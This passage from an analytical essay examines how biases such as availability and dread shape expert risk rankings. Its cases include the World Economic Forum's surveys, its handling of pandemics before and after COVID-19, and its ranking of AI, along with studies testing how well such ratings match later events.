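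For *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues told one group of people that motor accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and asked them to estimate the deaths from 40 other causes. People generally overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones, so the researchers fitted a curve to this pattern and looked for causes that departed from it.

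| Cause of death | Actual deaths a year | Average estimate | Estimate expected from the overall pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | About 190 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | About 380 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | About 6,300 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | About 20,000 |

The average estimate of deaths from botulism was about 190 times too high, mostly because people tend to overestimate rare causes of death. Features specific to botulism, such as its drama, at most doubled the estimate. The average estimate for diabetes, whose deaths draw little attention, was about a third of what the overall pattern predicts.

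News coverage was a plausible cause of the participants' errors, since the local newspaper reported 9.6 times as many homicides as suicides, although suicide was more common. The researchers warned some participants about the effects of publicity and memorable cases, but the warning did not improve their answers.

Later evidence weakens the link with the news. *The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) reanalysed the original data together with similar studies from Germany and Switzerland. The media over-reported dramatic causes of death in all three, but people overestimated those causes only in the original study. Deaths among people's own acquaintances predicted their estimates much better than media coverage did. Pachur notes that the media may still affect how concerned people are about a danger. A severity rating is closer to a measure of that concern than to an estimate of yearly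 deaths.

### Dread and shared alarm

In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Paul Slovic, one of the researchers behind the 1978 study, described two main factors that make a hazard seem risky, dread and unfamiliarity. Dread is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal, and unfamiliarity is high for those that are new, hard to observe and poorly understood. Laypeople's ratings of risk rose mainly with dread, while experts' ratings followed the expected number of deaths per year.

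An AI catastrophe would probably score high on both factors. Most members of a global panel are laypeople on most of the risks they rate, so dread could raise their ratings of AI if they have a catastrophe in mind. Dread should have little effect if they are thinking of a chatbot that gives wrong answers.

Alarm can also spread from person to person. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how a belief can seem more plausible because more people express it, which leads still more people to express it. Some adopt the belief because they know little about the subject and assume that others know more. Others repeat it to win approval or avoid criticism. Campaigners, companies and officials can start such a cascade deliberately by drawing attention to striking cases. Kuran and Sunstein note that these campaigns can expose neglected problems or spread false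 alarms.

People who complete a questionnaire alone have little reason to seek approval, so the first motive probably matters more for risk surveys. It is also reasonable, since few respondents can know much about all 33 of the Forum's risks, and following informed opinion is better than guessing. But if many of them follow the same commentators, a thousand answers may contain far fewer independent judgments. The Forum's own rankings could also make answers less independent, since respondents may have read the last edition before answering the next survey.

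### Do professionals react in the same way?

Hurricanes are an unusually clean test case, because a hurricane this year does not make another one more likely in the next few years. Dessaint and Matray (2017), in *Do managers overreact to salient risks?*, studied American companies near but outside a disaster area. Managers at these companies increased cash reserves by $15 million on average, relative to companies farther away. That is about what a company typically loses in market value when a hurricane hits it, but these companies had only a 6% chance of being hit by a major one.

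Managers built up extra cash after a hurricane struck nearby, but it was gone after about 21 months. They did this after the first and second nearby hurricanes but not after later ones. American companies exposed to earthquakes also raised their reserves after violent earthquakes in other countries.

Professional investors made a similar mistake. *Do Fund Managers Misestimate Climatic Disaster Risk* (Alok, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) found that fund managers close to a disaster avoided stocks from the affected area much more than distant managers did. The nearby managers did not have better information, and their aversion faded with time.

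Surveys of risk managers show large swings too. After COVID-19 arrived, 45% named pandemics as the top current risk, according to The Actuary's *An Evolving Emerging Risk*. The previous high was 8%, after the 2014 Ebola epidemic. Metro Atlanta CEO's *Emerging Risk Survey Reveals Risk Managers' Top Concerns* (2024) reports that climate change was the top emerging risk in November 2023 but fell to fourth in May 2024, when disruptive technology took first place. By November 2024 climate change was back in first place, tied with geopolitical instability, according to Albany CEO's *Annual Survey Reveals Risk Managers' Concerns* (2025).

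That pattern matches the Atlantic hurricane season, which is ending in November and has not begun in May. Two autumns and one spring are too few to establish a seasonal effect, but the organisers take the possibility seriously. Schraub and Rudolph, in *Spotting Potential Hazards on the Horizon*, say that the mid-year survey, which began in 2022, can reduce the influence of recent events on the results. The Forum surveys its panel only once a year, so it cannot reduce that influence in the same way.

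### The Forum's twenty-year record

In its 2025 report, the World Economic Forum reviewed how its panels since 2006 had ranked risks for the following ten years. The bursting of an asset bubble (a collapse in the price of overvalued assets such as houses or shares) was among the top long-term risks during the 2008 financial crisis and just afterwards. Its rank then fell sharply as the economy recovered. The actuaries' survey shows a similar decline, with asset price collapse reaching a new low in November 2024.

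Availability explains this well, since a crash is easiest to imagine just after one has happened. But the crisis also revealed weaknesses in banks that few people had known about, and governments later tightened the rules, so a well-informed panel might have become more worried and then less worried.

Armed conflict involving states rose from 24th to 7th between 2010 and 2011. The Forum suggests that the Syrian civil war, which began in March 2011, may be part of the reason, but the dates do not seem to fit. Elsewhere in the retrospective, a year refers to the edition of the report, and the 2011 edition came out in January, two months before the war began. The explanation could work only if the Forum dated this series by the year of the survey instead.

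Another survey recorded growing concern about geopolitical risks before the war. Risk managers' concern rose 10% from 2009 to 2010, which the Society of Actuaries' *Actuarial Survey Finds Emerging Geopolitical Risks Top of Mind* attributes to rising political tensions. Concern about economic risks fell 7% as the financial crisis receded. Conflict may therefore have climbed the Forum's list partly because economic risks were moving down it.

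The Forum's panel also ranked conflict higher in 2015 than in 2014, as the war in Syria escalated. The timing fits this time, but Russia had also annexed Crimea in March 2014, and the ranking cannot show which event mattered more. Most years have some war, crash or disaster that could explain a change after the fact.

Technological risks have been among the most volatile in the ten-year rankings. The Forum says this may be because the items are relatively new. In 2006 the category included nanotechnology, electromagnetic fields and "pervasive computing", while today it includes AI and misinformation. Some of the volatility may therefore come from changes to the list rather than from events.

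Some large rises last. Critical change to Earth systems jumped from 21st to 4th between 2013 and 2014 and has not fallen below 6th since. A lasting rise like this is harder to explain by the memory of a single event, although repeated news about the climate could keep reminding the experts of the subject.

### Telling bias from reasonable updating

People should change their estimates of a risk when they learn something new from an event, but the more they already knew, the smaller the change should be. Suppose someone has a 50-year record that contains one disaster and estimates the yearly chance at 2%. If another disaster happens the next year, the record contains two in 51 years, and the estimate rises to 3.9%. Someone with a 1,000-year record of 20 disasters also starts at 2%, but another disaster the next year raises the estimate only to 2.1%.

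A reasonable increase should also last. After ten quiet years, the person with the short record would still put the chance at 2 in 61, or 3.3%, and it would take 49 quiet years for the estimate to return to 2%. If people are relying on availability instead, the increase should depend on how vivid the event was and fade as the memory does. Dessaint and Matray doubt that the managers were learning, because managers who had discovered a danger they used to ignore would not have gone back to their old cash reserves within two years.

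How long a reaction lasts is less conclusive when people forget what they have learned. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Gallagher (2013) found that flood insurance purchases in the United States jump in the year after a flood, then steadily decline to their earlier level. The model that fit best assumed that people update their estimates correctly from the floods they know about, but forget older floods or never hear of them. In a summary of this research, the American Economic Association (2016) puts more weight on attention, because people who saw a flood on their local television news reacted similarly however far away it was. The summary also notes that purchases fell faster in places with many new residents, who had no memory of the flood. The Forum's panel also gains and loses members every year, so a risk could fall in the ranking without any member forgetting anything.

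The danger itself may also increase and then decrease. A hurricane this year barely changes the chance of one next year, but a war can spread, and a banking crisis can weaken other banks. In the 2026 edition, geoeconomic confrontation rose eight places to first in the two-year ranking after a year of trade disputes that were still unresolved. It is reasonable for such a risk to rise sharply in the ranking and to fall once the disputes end.

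Rankings alone are weak evidence of bias. They contain no probabilities, so nobody can calculate whether the panel moved too far. They also show only relative positions, so AI could fall several places because a war broke out, even if everybody still considered it just as dangerous. A new threat might also draw attention away from older ones. The Actuary's *The Risks Reshaping 2026* (2026) discusses this idea as the "finite pool of worry", meaning that people have a limited capacity for concern.

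A better test would be to ask the same people for probabilities before and after an event that provides no evidence about the real risk, such as the release of a film about an AI disaster. If their estimates rose and then returned to normal within weeks, availability would be the most likely explanation.

### A catastrophe that nobody can remember

There has been no AI catastrophe for anyone to recall. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people judge the likelihood of unprecedented events by trying to imagine a story that leads from the present to the outcome. They treat the event as impossible or very unlikely if they cannot think of a reasonable story, but one compelling story makes it seem probable.

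Past experience limits what people imagine. Tversky and Kahneman cite a 1962 study in which flood plain managers seemed to prepare only for losses as large as those from recent floods. Panel members who have seen AI produce fake videos and faulty legal advice may likewise treat harms of that size as the worst they need to consider. Pachur's finding about acquaintances also suggests that they would rate AI's risk lower, since few of them will know anyone who has died because of it.

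Films can make a risk seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman thought many of their readers would have noticed this effect after watching a film about accidental nuclear war. Stories about hostile machines are common, so human extinction caused by AI may be easier to picture than an engineered pandemic or the collapse of an ecosystem. However, a familiar plot can also make the danger seem fictional. Using AI products every day reminds people that AI is powerful, but it also gives them many examples of AI being harmless.

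The availability heuristic does not predict whether panels will overrate or underrate catastrophic AI risk. The lack of past examples also does not explain why the Forum's panel rates AI so much higher over ten years than over two, because respondents have no past AI catastrophe to draw on for either rating. Availability could explain the difference only if respondents found a disaster easier to imagine further in the future.

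### AI's rank and news about AI

If memorable news drives the rankings, AI should have climbed after the releases that brought it to wide attention. The table compares changes in several surveys with well-known AI releases.

| Survey | Change | AI releases in between |
|---|---|---|
| Actuaries, 2022 to May 2024 | Disruptive technology rose from outside the top five to 1st | ChatGPT (November 2022), GPT-4 (March 2023) |
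| Forum, risks for the coming year, 2025 to 2026 editions | AI rose from outside the top ten to 8th | DeepSeek's R1 (January 2025), GPT-5 (August 2025) |
| Allianz, 2025 to 2026 | AI rose from 10th to 2nd | R1, GPT-5 |
| Forum, two-year severity, 2024 to 2026 editions | AI fell from 29th to 30th | GPT-4o (May 2024), R1, GPT-5 |

The first three rows fit the theory. Vision Monday's *Risk Managers Face Diverse Concerns in 2024 Actuary Report Says* describes the rise of disruptive technology as the biggest change from earlier surveys, and the organisers listed the arrival of ChatGPT among the recent events reflected in the top choices. But the reaction was slow, as climate change still ranked first in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release.

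The last row is an exception, because AI products became far more visible between 2023 and 2025 but the Forum's panel kept AI near the bottom of the two-year ranking. One possible reason is that respondents favor whatever comes to mind first when they vote for a single risk, whereas when they rate every item for severity, seeing the full list can remind them of risks that are not in the news.

Some of the concern about new technology came before the publicity around ChatGPT. In the 2022 edition, published ten months before ChatGPT's release, the Forum's panel had already ranked its broader item on technological harm among the top ten risks for the next ten years.

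The comparison cannot show that news caused any of these changes. AI companies release new models so often that almost any rise will follow a release, and there is no similar panel that missed the news to compare against. The organisers also follow the news, and they decide when to list AI as a separate item, so its first appearance on a list reflects their judgment before the panel's.

The dates also cannot show whether the panels overreacted. A new AI model differs from a nearby hurricane because it provides evidence about what AI can do. The record of advanced AI is short, so a single release can reasonably change an estimate a lot, as in the example with the 50-year record. Estimates can also fall, as they did for three concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's smaller project, who lowered theirs because of the attention that followed GPT-4.

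A long period with little news about AI would help show whether expert panels had learned from earlier news or mainly reacted to the publicity. If AI kept its abilities during that time, a panel that had learned from the news should still rate it about as highly two years later. There has been no such period since ChatGPT's release.

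## How pandemics were rated before and after 2020

COVID-19 is a rare chance to compare a global-risk ranking with a global disaster. The World Economic Forum has covered pandemics since its first report in 2006. It published the 2020 edition on 15 January, eight days before China locked down Wuhan, and did not mention COVID-19, according to Knutson's *The World Economic Forum on Pandemic Alert* (2020). Some people argue that panels that underrated pandemics are probably underrating AI too.

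### Infectious disease in the Forum's rankings

Until 2021, the World Economic Forum ranked risks separately by likelihood and by impact, in most editions over a ten-year horizon. Its *Global Risks Report 2020* and *Global Risks Report 2021* together list the top five risks for every year from 2007 to 2021, and the top ten for 2020 and 2021.

| Edition | Likelihood | Impact or severity |
|---|---|---|
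| 2006 | Business leaders' main worry for the coming year | Level with several other risks |
| 2007 | Outside the top five | 4th |
| 2008 | Outside the top five | 5th |
| 2009 to 2014 | Outside the top five | Outside the top five |
| 2015 | Outside the top five | 2nd |
| 2016 to 2019 | Outside the top five | Outside the top five |
| 2020 | Outside the top ten | 10th |
| 2021 | 4th | 1st |
| 2022 | No separate rating | 6th over ten years |
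| 2023 and 2024 | No separate rating | Outside the top ten over two and ten years |
| 2025 and 2026 | No separate rating | 27th over two years, outside the top ten over ten |

Sources disagree about two of these rows. Down To Earth's *Infectious diseases bigger global threat than climate change* (2021) states that infectious disease ranked first for impact in 2006. But the Associated Press' *Study* (2006), a news story from the week of publication, reports that the Forum rated terrorist attacks and a bigger oil price shock as dangerous as bird flu, but less likely in the coming year. Bird flu apparently stood out for its likelihood rather than its impact.

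Heires (2021), in *World Economic Forum*, says that infectious diseases ranked 10th for likelihood in 2020 and did not otherwise make the top ten. But in the Forum's own lists for that year, they came 10th for impact and missed the top ten for likelihood.

Changes in method make ratings from distant years hard to compare. For the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2007* (2007), experts placed 23 risks in bands of likelihood and severity, measuring severity in dollars and in deaths. They used actuarial methods in the few cases where they had enough data. According to beSpacific's *World Economic Forum, Global Risks 2012 Seventh Edition* (2012), the 2012 edition replaced the dollars and deaths with a five-point scale, and 469 experts and industry leaders used it to rate 50 risks. The early lists also separated pandemics from infectious diseases in the developing world, while later ones had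 a single item for infectious diseases. However, the 2020 and 2021 editions used the same five-point scales, so a change of scale cannot explain the rise of infectious diseases from 10th to 1st.

The ranks were a poor guide to when a pandemic would come. Bird flu was the main worry in 2006, but no bird flu pandemic followed. Pandemics were outside the top five in January 2009, five months before the World Health Organization declared a swine flu pandemic. Infectious diseases ranked 2nd for impact in 2015, during an Ebola epidemic largely confined to West Africa, but had fallen to 10th when COVID-19 arrived. They then rose to 1st, but two editions later were outside the top ten.

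### Warnings in the text

The Forum kept writing about pandemics while the rankings rose and fell. In 2006 it warned of a "lethal flu" that global travel would help to spread. In 2007 it published a scenario that resembles the events of 2020 in many details.

In the scenario, reports of a new virus emerge in Asia in January 2008. Neighbouring countries close their borders, airlines ground flights to South-East Asia, and the oil price crashes. Conspiracy theories, many of them aimed at ethnic minorities, spread as part of what the scenario calls an "infodemic", the rapid spread of false or incomplete information. A partly effective vaccine is ready after a year, about as long as the first COVID-19 vaccines took. The scenario's death toll of one million worldwide was much too optimistic. The WHO later estimated that the COVID-19 pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021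 alone.

The same report contained two other scenarios. In one, terrorists attack several oil tankers in the Malacca Straits in 2008 and oil producers build political alliances known as "ChavPec", neither of which happened. The Forum stated that none of the scenarios was a prediction. The pandemic scenario looks prophetic partly because readers know what happened later and remember it rather than the other two.

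Later warnings were less detailed. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2009* still rated pandemics high, particularly for potential severity, but did not discuss them at length because the financial crisis took up most of the report. The Forum's *Global Risks Report 2019* had a chapter called "Going Viral", which warned of complacency and described "Disease X", a placeholder that the WHO uses to direct research towards diseases that do not yet spread easily among people.

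The World Economic Forum (2019) also published a paper with the Harvard Global Health Institute in the same week, and warned that the world was not ready for a significant pandemic. It cited one estimate that influenza pandemics cost about $60 billion a year on average. A second estimate, which included the value of years of life lost, was $570 billion a year, or 0.7% of global GDP, almost two-thirds of the $890 billion a year it cited for climate change. The 2019 panel placed failure of climate action in the top five risks for both likelihood and impact, but did not place infectious diseases in the top five for either.

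StrategicRisk's *The COVID-19 pandemic shows we must reduce our blind spots to risk* notes that the 2020 edition again described health systems as under-prepared for new infectious diseases.

### What kind of failure was it?

The Forum has defended its record by pointing to these warnings. When it launched the 2021 edition, its managing director, Saadia Zahidi, said a global pandemic was "something this report has been highlighting since 2006", according to the World Economic Forum's *The World Needs to Wake Up to Long-Term Risks* (2021). Emilio Granados Franco, lead author of the 2020 edition, told Knutson that the 2016 edition had warned that Ebola would not be the last such outbreak.

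This is a good defence of the Forum, but not of the ranking. The Forum covers dozens of risks every year, so it will nearly always have warned about the one that happens. A government with a limited budget needs to know which warnings matter most, and in January 2020 the panel ranked nine other risks above infectious diseases for impact.

The low rank for likelihood was probably reasonable. Three influenza pandemics, in 1918, 1957 and 1968, each killed roughly a million people or more. Three in the 120 years from 1900 to 2019 is a rate of 2.5% a year, which gives a 22% chance of at least one in ten years (1 − 0.975¹⁰). The panel ranked extreme weather as the most likely risk. Extreme weather causes disasters every year, so even a perfectly informed panel would have ranked a pandemic well below it.

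The rank for impact is harder to defend. The panel placed cyberattacks, a breakdown of information infrastructure and human-made environmental disasters above infectious diseases. Yet it was known before COVID-19 that the 1918 influenza had killed tens of millions of people, far more than any cyberattack or oil spill has. The respondents may have been thinking of a typical outbreak instead of the worst plausible one, and the five-point scale did not specify which to rate.

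COVID-19 should have changed estimates of how likely pandemics are only a little. A fourth pandemic in 121 years raises the yearly rate from 2.5% to 3.3%, and the ten-year chance from 22% to 29%. Some rise in the impact ranking was reasonable, because COVID-19 provided new evidence about impact. Governments had never closed so much of the world economy to stop a disease, and the World Economic Forum cited a forecast that world output would shrink by 4.4% in 2020, compared with 0.1% in the financial crisis of 2008–2009.

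The fall after 2021 is harder to justify. Vaccines and immunity made COVID-19 less dangerous, but they offer little protection against an unrelated virus. Faster vaccine development would help in the next pandemic, but probably not enough to justify such a large fall. The Forum also changed its questions in 2022, and its two-year ranking gives less weight to rare events. But infectious diseases had also left the top ten of the ten-year ranking by 2023.

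The panel's main failure was that it ranked pandemics too low. The organisers put the danger on the list and described it well, but the respondents gave too little weight to the damage a rare event could do. Nobody knows how much a higher rank would have helped. Governments had many other warnings, and most were still short of masks and tests in March 2020.

### Brende's account of blind spots

Børge Brende, then president of the World Economic Forum, discussed the ranking in the Forum's *COVID-19 pandemic shows we must reduce our blind spots to risk* (2020). He essentially described the availability heuristic, arguing that people feel most threatened by risks they can readily perceive, through personal exposure or the news, and tend not to notice others.

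His main evidence was the survey. Infectious diseases had made the top five only once in the previous decade, just after the Ebola epidemic. They dropped out the following year, although respondents were supposed to be thinking ten years ahead. Climate-related risks began to dominate in 2016. Brende considered this "no coincidence", because 2016 was then the warmest year on record.

The Ebola example is convincing. An epidemic in 2014 and 2015 is weak evidence about the danger of a pandemic in 2024, so there was no good reason for the ten-year impact ranking to rise and fall with it. Swine flu fits less well, because infectious disease did not return to the top five in 2010 even though the pandemic had dominated the news for much of 2009. The disease turned out milder than many had feared, which may have reassured the panel.

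The Forum published the 2016 edition in January, so its panel could not have been reacting to that year's temperatures. Failure of climate action had also been in the top five for impact in each of the three previous editions, so its rise looks more like a gradual change of opinion than a reaction to one hot year.

Brende, the Forum's president, recommended closer cooperation between governments, businesses and international organisations, because different groups notice different risks. But the survey already drew on about 1,000 respondents from all of these groups, and still had the blind spot he described. His remedy was much like one the Forum had suggested thirteen years earlier. Its 2007 report named availability, the bias he was describing, as one of roughly 80 that distort judgments of risk, and suggested that "highly diversified networks" could help to overcome several of them.

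A diverse panel helps only if its members can change each other's minds, and GRPS respondents answer alone.

### The UK's risk register

The British government used specialists instead of a broad panel, and it ranked pandemics much higher than the Forum did. Its *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* (2017) gave pandemic influenza the highest possible impact score and warned of up to 750,000 deaths in the UK.

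However, the register listed other new infections as a separate risk and gave them a far lower impact rating. Its estimate for an outbreak of an emerging infectious disease was up to 100 deaths. COVID-19, which belonged in this category, killed more than 200,000 people in the UK.

Influenza had caused several pandemics in the twentieth century. The best-known recent coronavirus outbreak, SARS in 2002 and 2003, had killed fewer than 1,000 people worldwide. Officials therefore had a long record for the influenza category and a short, reassuring one for coronaviruses. A single category for "a new respiratory virus" would have drawn more attention to what the two had in common, such as the need for protective equipment and hospital beds.

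The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report, *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024), that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. Planners relied too heavily on a single worst-case scenario. They concentrated on coping with a disease after it had spread and thought too little about how to stop it. The inquiry also found that ministers did not hear a wide enough range of scientific advice, and that advisers were prone to groupthink.

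The UK Covid-19 Inquiry made ten recommendations in its first report. One was to assess a range of scenarios for each type of emergency instead of a single one. Others were to hold a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, to have outsiders challenge official plans, and to set up an independent body to advise on preparedness.

The UK put a pandemic at the top of its risk list and still lacked a plan for COVID-19, which weakens the idea that a higher ranking would have been enough.

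### The Global Health Security Index

In October 2019, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first *Global Health Security Index*, which scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. It did not estimate the likelihood of a pandemic. The United States ranked first and the UK second. More than a million Americans then died of COVID-19, while New Zealand, which had ranked 35th, had one of the lowest death rates among rich countries.

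Reported COVID-19 deaths are a misleading test of the Global Health Security Index, though many commentators concluded from them that the index was worthless. Countries with high scores tend to have older populations, who are more likely to die of COVID-19, and to record deaths more completely. *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality standardised for under-reporting and age structure* (Ledesma et al., 2023) adjusted for both and found that countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths.

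The United States remains an embarrassing exception. Its score reflected its laboratories, hospitals and plans, but an index cannot easily measure whether political leaders will follow a plan or have the public's trust.

### A survey of specialists in 2008

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford University asked participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks to give probabilities instead of ratings. Their *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008) gives the median estimates for events before 2100.

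| Cause | At least a million deaths | At least a billion deaths | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worst natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| The worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |

COVID-19 fits the first cell if the virus had a natural origin, which some people dispute. The specialists thought such a pandemic more likely than not, but their estimate was low compared with the historical record. Three pandemics between 1900 and 2007 imply a chance of more than 90% of at least one in the 92 years to 2100. The specialists may have expected modern medicine to keep the death toll below a million, or they may not have consulted the record.

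The ranking depends on how severe the outcome is. Experts rated a natural pandemic six times as likely as AI to kill a million people, but they rated AI 100 times as likely as a natural pandemic to cause extinction.

Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results with caution. They had surveyed people who chose to attend a conference on catastrophe, and they warned that several biases had probably affected the answers.

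### The insurers before and after

The people insurers surveyed did no better at anticipating a pandemic than the Forum's panel, even though insurers have a financial reason to think about rare disasters. Pandemics came 17th in Allianz's survey for 2020, named by 3% of respondents, and 2nd a year later. AXA's experts moved them from 8th in 2019 to 1st in 2020.

Allianz asked about business risks for the year ahead, so its respondents' low rating of pandemics was easier to justify than that of the Forum's respondents. A 2.5% chance of a pandemic in any one year is small compared with the risk of a cyberattack, which many companies face every week. The rating could have been correct even though a pandemic followed.

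### "Panels underrated pandemics, so they underrate AI"

The argument from pandemics to AI holds only if panels underrated pandemics, the reason they did so also applies to AI, and pandemics are a fair example of how panels treat the risks they rank low.

The Forum's panel probably underrated the impact of pandemics, but the evidence for this is the history of earlier pandemics, not the arrival of COVID-19. One event cannot refute a low probability. Suppose one forecaster gave a 20% chance of a pandemic within ten years, another gave 30%, and a reader trusted both equally. After a pandemic, the reader should think there is a 60% chance that the second forecaster had the better estimate (0.3 / (0.2 + 0.3)), up from 50%. If the first forecaster had said 0.1%, the figure would be 99.7%. COVID-19 is therefore strong evidence against the view that a pandemic was almost impossible. The Forum's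 respondents did not give probabilities, so nobody can tell how many of them held that view.

People remember the panel's rating of infectious disease because the danger came true. The 2020 list had 30 risks, so 20 fell outside the top ten for impact. Suppose each of those 20 had a 5% chance of causing a global crisis within ten years, independently of the others, and the panel knew this. On average, one of them would cause a crisis, and the chance of at least one doing so would be 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Critics could then cite that risk as proof that the panel had failed to see the danger, although the panel had made no mistake.

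Business leaders worried most about bird flu in 2006, and no bird flu pandemic followed. Someone who thinks fear of AI is exaggerated could cite that example as easily as others cite 2020 to argue the opposite. A fair test would compare the ratings of all the listed risks with what later happened.

Brende's explanation is that pandemics had faded from view. That was true in 2019, when few people in rich countries had lived through a severe one. AI is constantly in the news, and the Forum's panel already ranks it 5th over ten years, higher than it ranked infectious diseases for impact just before COVID-19. If panels neglect risks that are out of sight, they are unlikely to neglect AI, although they could neglect its most extreme outcomes.

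Other causes apply better to AI. A rating scale that left respondents unsure whether to consider a typical outbreak or the worst one creates the same confusion when they rate AI. Planners could also repeat the British mistake by dividing AI risk into familiar harms, such as fraud and bias, and a vague remainder. They might then prepare well for the familiar harms but hardly at all for the rest.

In 2019, anyone could have checked the panel's view of pandemics against a century of outbreaks, but no such record exists for AI catastrophes. A critic who says the panel rates AI too low has to rely on theory, trends in what AI can do, or other people's forecasts, all of which are open to dispute. The lack of a record does not make the risk small, but it leaves critics without the kind of evidence that most strongly showed panels were wrong about pandemics.

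Defenders of the analogy have a good reply in the British register. The government took pandemic influenza seriously, which had a base rate, but expected only up to 100 deaths from a coronavirus pandemic, which had no modern precedent. The danger that planners underrated most was the one that, like AI, had no record. But this is a single case, chosen afterwards, and SARS had at least shown officials that a new coronavirus could spread between continents.

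The analogy with pandemics shows that a low rank is weak reassurance. In 2019 and 2020, the Forum published detailed warnings about infectious disease alongside a panel ranking that gave it little prominence. In 2026, it published a chapter on loss of control over AI alongside a two-year ranking that put AI 30th. The earlier warnings proved justified, which is a reason to judge the AI chapter on its merits, whatever the panel's rank, but not evidence that its warnings will prove justified too.

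## How past rankings and forecasts compare with later events

COVID-19 tested the Forum's panel on one risk. Two groups of researchers have compared the panel's ratings with events across the whole list of risks. One found that the ratings matched historical shocks poorly, while the other called the experts' forecasts nearly perfect. Forecasts about AI can be tested more strictly, because many of them were about whether a specific result would happen by a specific date.

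### What a check requires

Researchers can score a forecast only if it gives a defined event, a date and a probability. One forecast rarely shows much about the forecaster, so researchers look at calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If someone gives 20 unrelated events a 10% chance each, about two should happen. If none happens, the forecasts may still be fine, because correct forecasts would have a 12% chance of that result (0.9²⁰). If eight happen, the forecasts were almost certainly too low, because the chance of eight or more would be less than one in a thousand if they were correct.

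A severity rank covers a set period but has no defined event or probability. Readers can still compare a panel's ranking with later events, for example by ordering the listed risks by the damage each one did and comparing that order with the panel's. They would need a common measure for the damage from wars, inequality and lost species, and the choice of measure would partly decide the result. Luck would also affect the result, because a risk with a 10% chance of doing terrible harm may deserve a high severity rating but will look overrated nine times out of ten.

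In an informal comparison in its 2025 edition, the World Economic Forum wrote that Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the wars in the Middle East and Sudan had "validated" the panel's heightened long-term concern about armed conflict, which had risen in the ten-year ranking in 2010–2011 and again in 2014–2015. The invasion of February 2022 falls within ten years of the second rise, but the ten-year period from January 2011 had already ended. Large wars also break out in most decades, so almost any high rank for conflict would have been validated in this way.

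### Two verdicts on the Forum's ratings

*Multi-decadal analysis of major global risk assessments reveals consistent biases*, a preprint on the 2006 to 2024 editions, compares the likelihood ratings with historical shocks and reports "consistent misalignment across most risk categories". It also finds that, compared with the survey results, the Forum's text overemphasises economic matters and neglects environmental and social ones. For pandemics, however, the text was a better guide than the ranking, so readers cannot assume that either is always more reliable.

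The Forum's methods limit what such a comparison can show. The Forum stopped asking for separate likelihood ratings in 2022, so most of the usable ratings come from earlier editions. Most of those ratings covered the following ten years, and the period for the 2021 edition does not end until 2031, so a risk that looks overrated now may still happen.

Szymanski, Lin and colleagues (2015) reached the favourable verdict in *Failure dynamics of the global risk network*. They used the 2013 edition, for which more than 1,000 experts rated the likelihood of 50 risks over the next decade from 1 to 5. The researchers then searched news, academic articles and Wikipedia, and marked each risk as active or inactive in every month from January 2000 to December 2012, which gave them 7,800 data points.

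In the model, a risk can start by itself or because a connected risk is active, just as a house can catch fire by itself or from a burning neighbour. Two risks count as connected if at least one expert named them as a linked pair.

The researchers turn the ratings into probabilities using three parameters, α, β and γ, which are the same for every risk. They first rescale a rating L to p = (L − 1)/4, so that 1 becomes 0% and 5 becomes 100%. The chance that a risk starts by itself within a decade is 1 − (1 − p)^α. A similar formula with β gives the chance that an active risk sets off a connected one, and another with γ gives the chance that an active risk continues.

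If α is 1, the formula reduces to p, and an average rating of 4 means a 75% chance within the decade. When the researchers ignored the connections, an α of 0.91 fitted the historical record best, which lowers the 75% to 72%, but an α of 1 fitted almost as well. They concluded that the experts' ratings were already excellent estimates of ten-year probabilities, and called them a "nearly perfect forecast" of how often risks materialise from all causes combined.

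| Model | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Every risk equally likely | −437.1 |
| Experts' ratings, no spread between risks | −420.1 |
| Experts' ratings, with spread between risks | −415.6 |

The log-likelihood measures how probable the recorded history is under a model. Values closer to zero are better, and each one-point increase multiplies the probability by about 2.7. The recorded history was about 24 million times as probable under the experts' ratings as under equal ratings, and adding the connections made it another 90 times as probable. The panel could clearly tell risks that are often active from risks that seldom are.

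But this was not a forecast, because the Forum published the ratings in January 2013 and the events end in December 2012. A respondent who had watched income inequality for a decade and then rated it very likely was partly describing the past. Szymanski and colleagues also used the same 13 years to choose the three numbers and to judge the fit. The results barely changed when they added random errors to the ratings, which shows that the model is stable but doesn't show that it can predict later events.

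A real test would have required fitting the three numbers to events up to 2012 and then calculating probabilities for the years that followed. *Evolution of the Global Risk Network Mean-Field Stability Point* (Niu, Moussawi and colleagues, 2017) extended the record to August 2017 but estimated the numbers again. The new α was almost three quarters higher, and β had more than doubled. The Forum had cut its list from 50 risks to 30, which may explain part of the change, but the old numbers still would not have worked well for the later years. The paper also reports that most risks in the earlier record were continually active or continually dormant, so the 7,800 data points contain much less independent evidence than their number suggests.

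### What counted as an event

The good fit also depends on when the researchers counted a risk as active. *Evolution of Threats in the Global Risk Network* (Niu, Moussawi and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules for an updated version of the record.

| Risk | Active when |
|---|---|
| Unemployment | The US rate is above 7.5% or the EU rate is above 9.5% |
| Severe income disparity | The richest 1% of Americans receive more than 20% of income |
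| Energy price shock | The oil price changes by more than $40 a barrel in a year |
| Failure to deal with climate change | A climate-related disaster such as a hurricane costs more than $1 billion |
| Large terrorist attack | At least 100 people die, 300 are injured or 20 children die |

Many of these thresholds are low for a global risk, and some depend on a single country. They also don't measure scale. The researchers list SARS, which killed fewer than 1,000 people, among the infectious diseases that made that risk active, and COVID-19 would have received the same mark. A panel could therefore score well on this record without being able to predict which outbreak would shut down the world economy.

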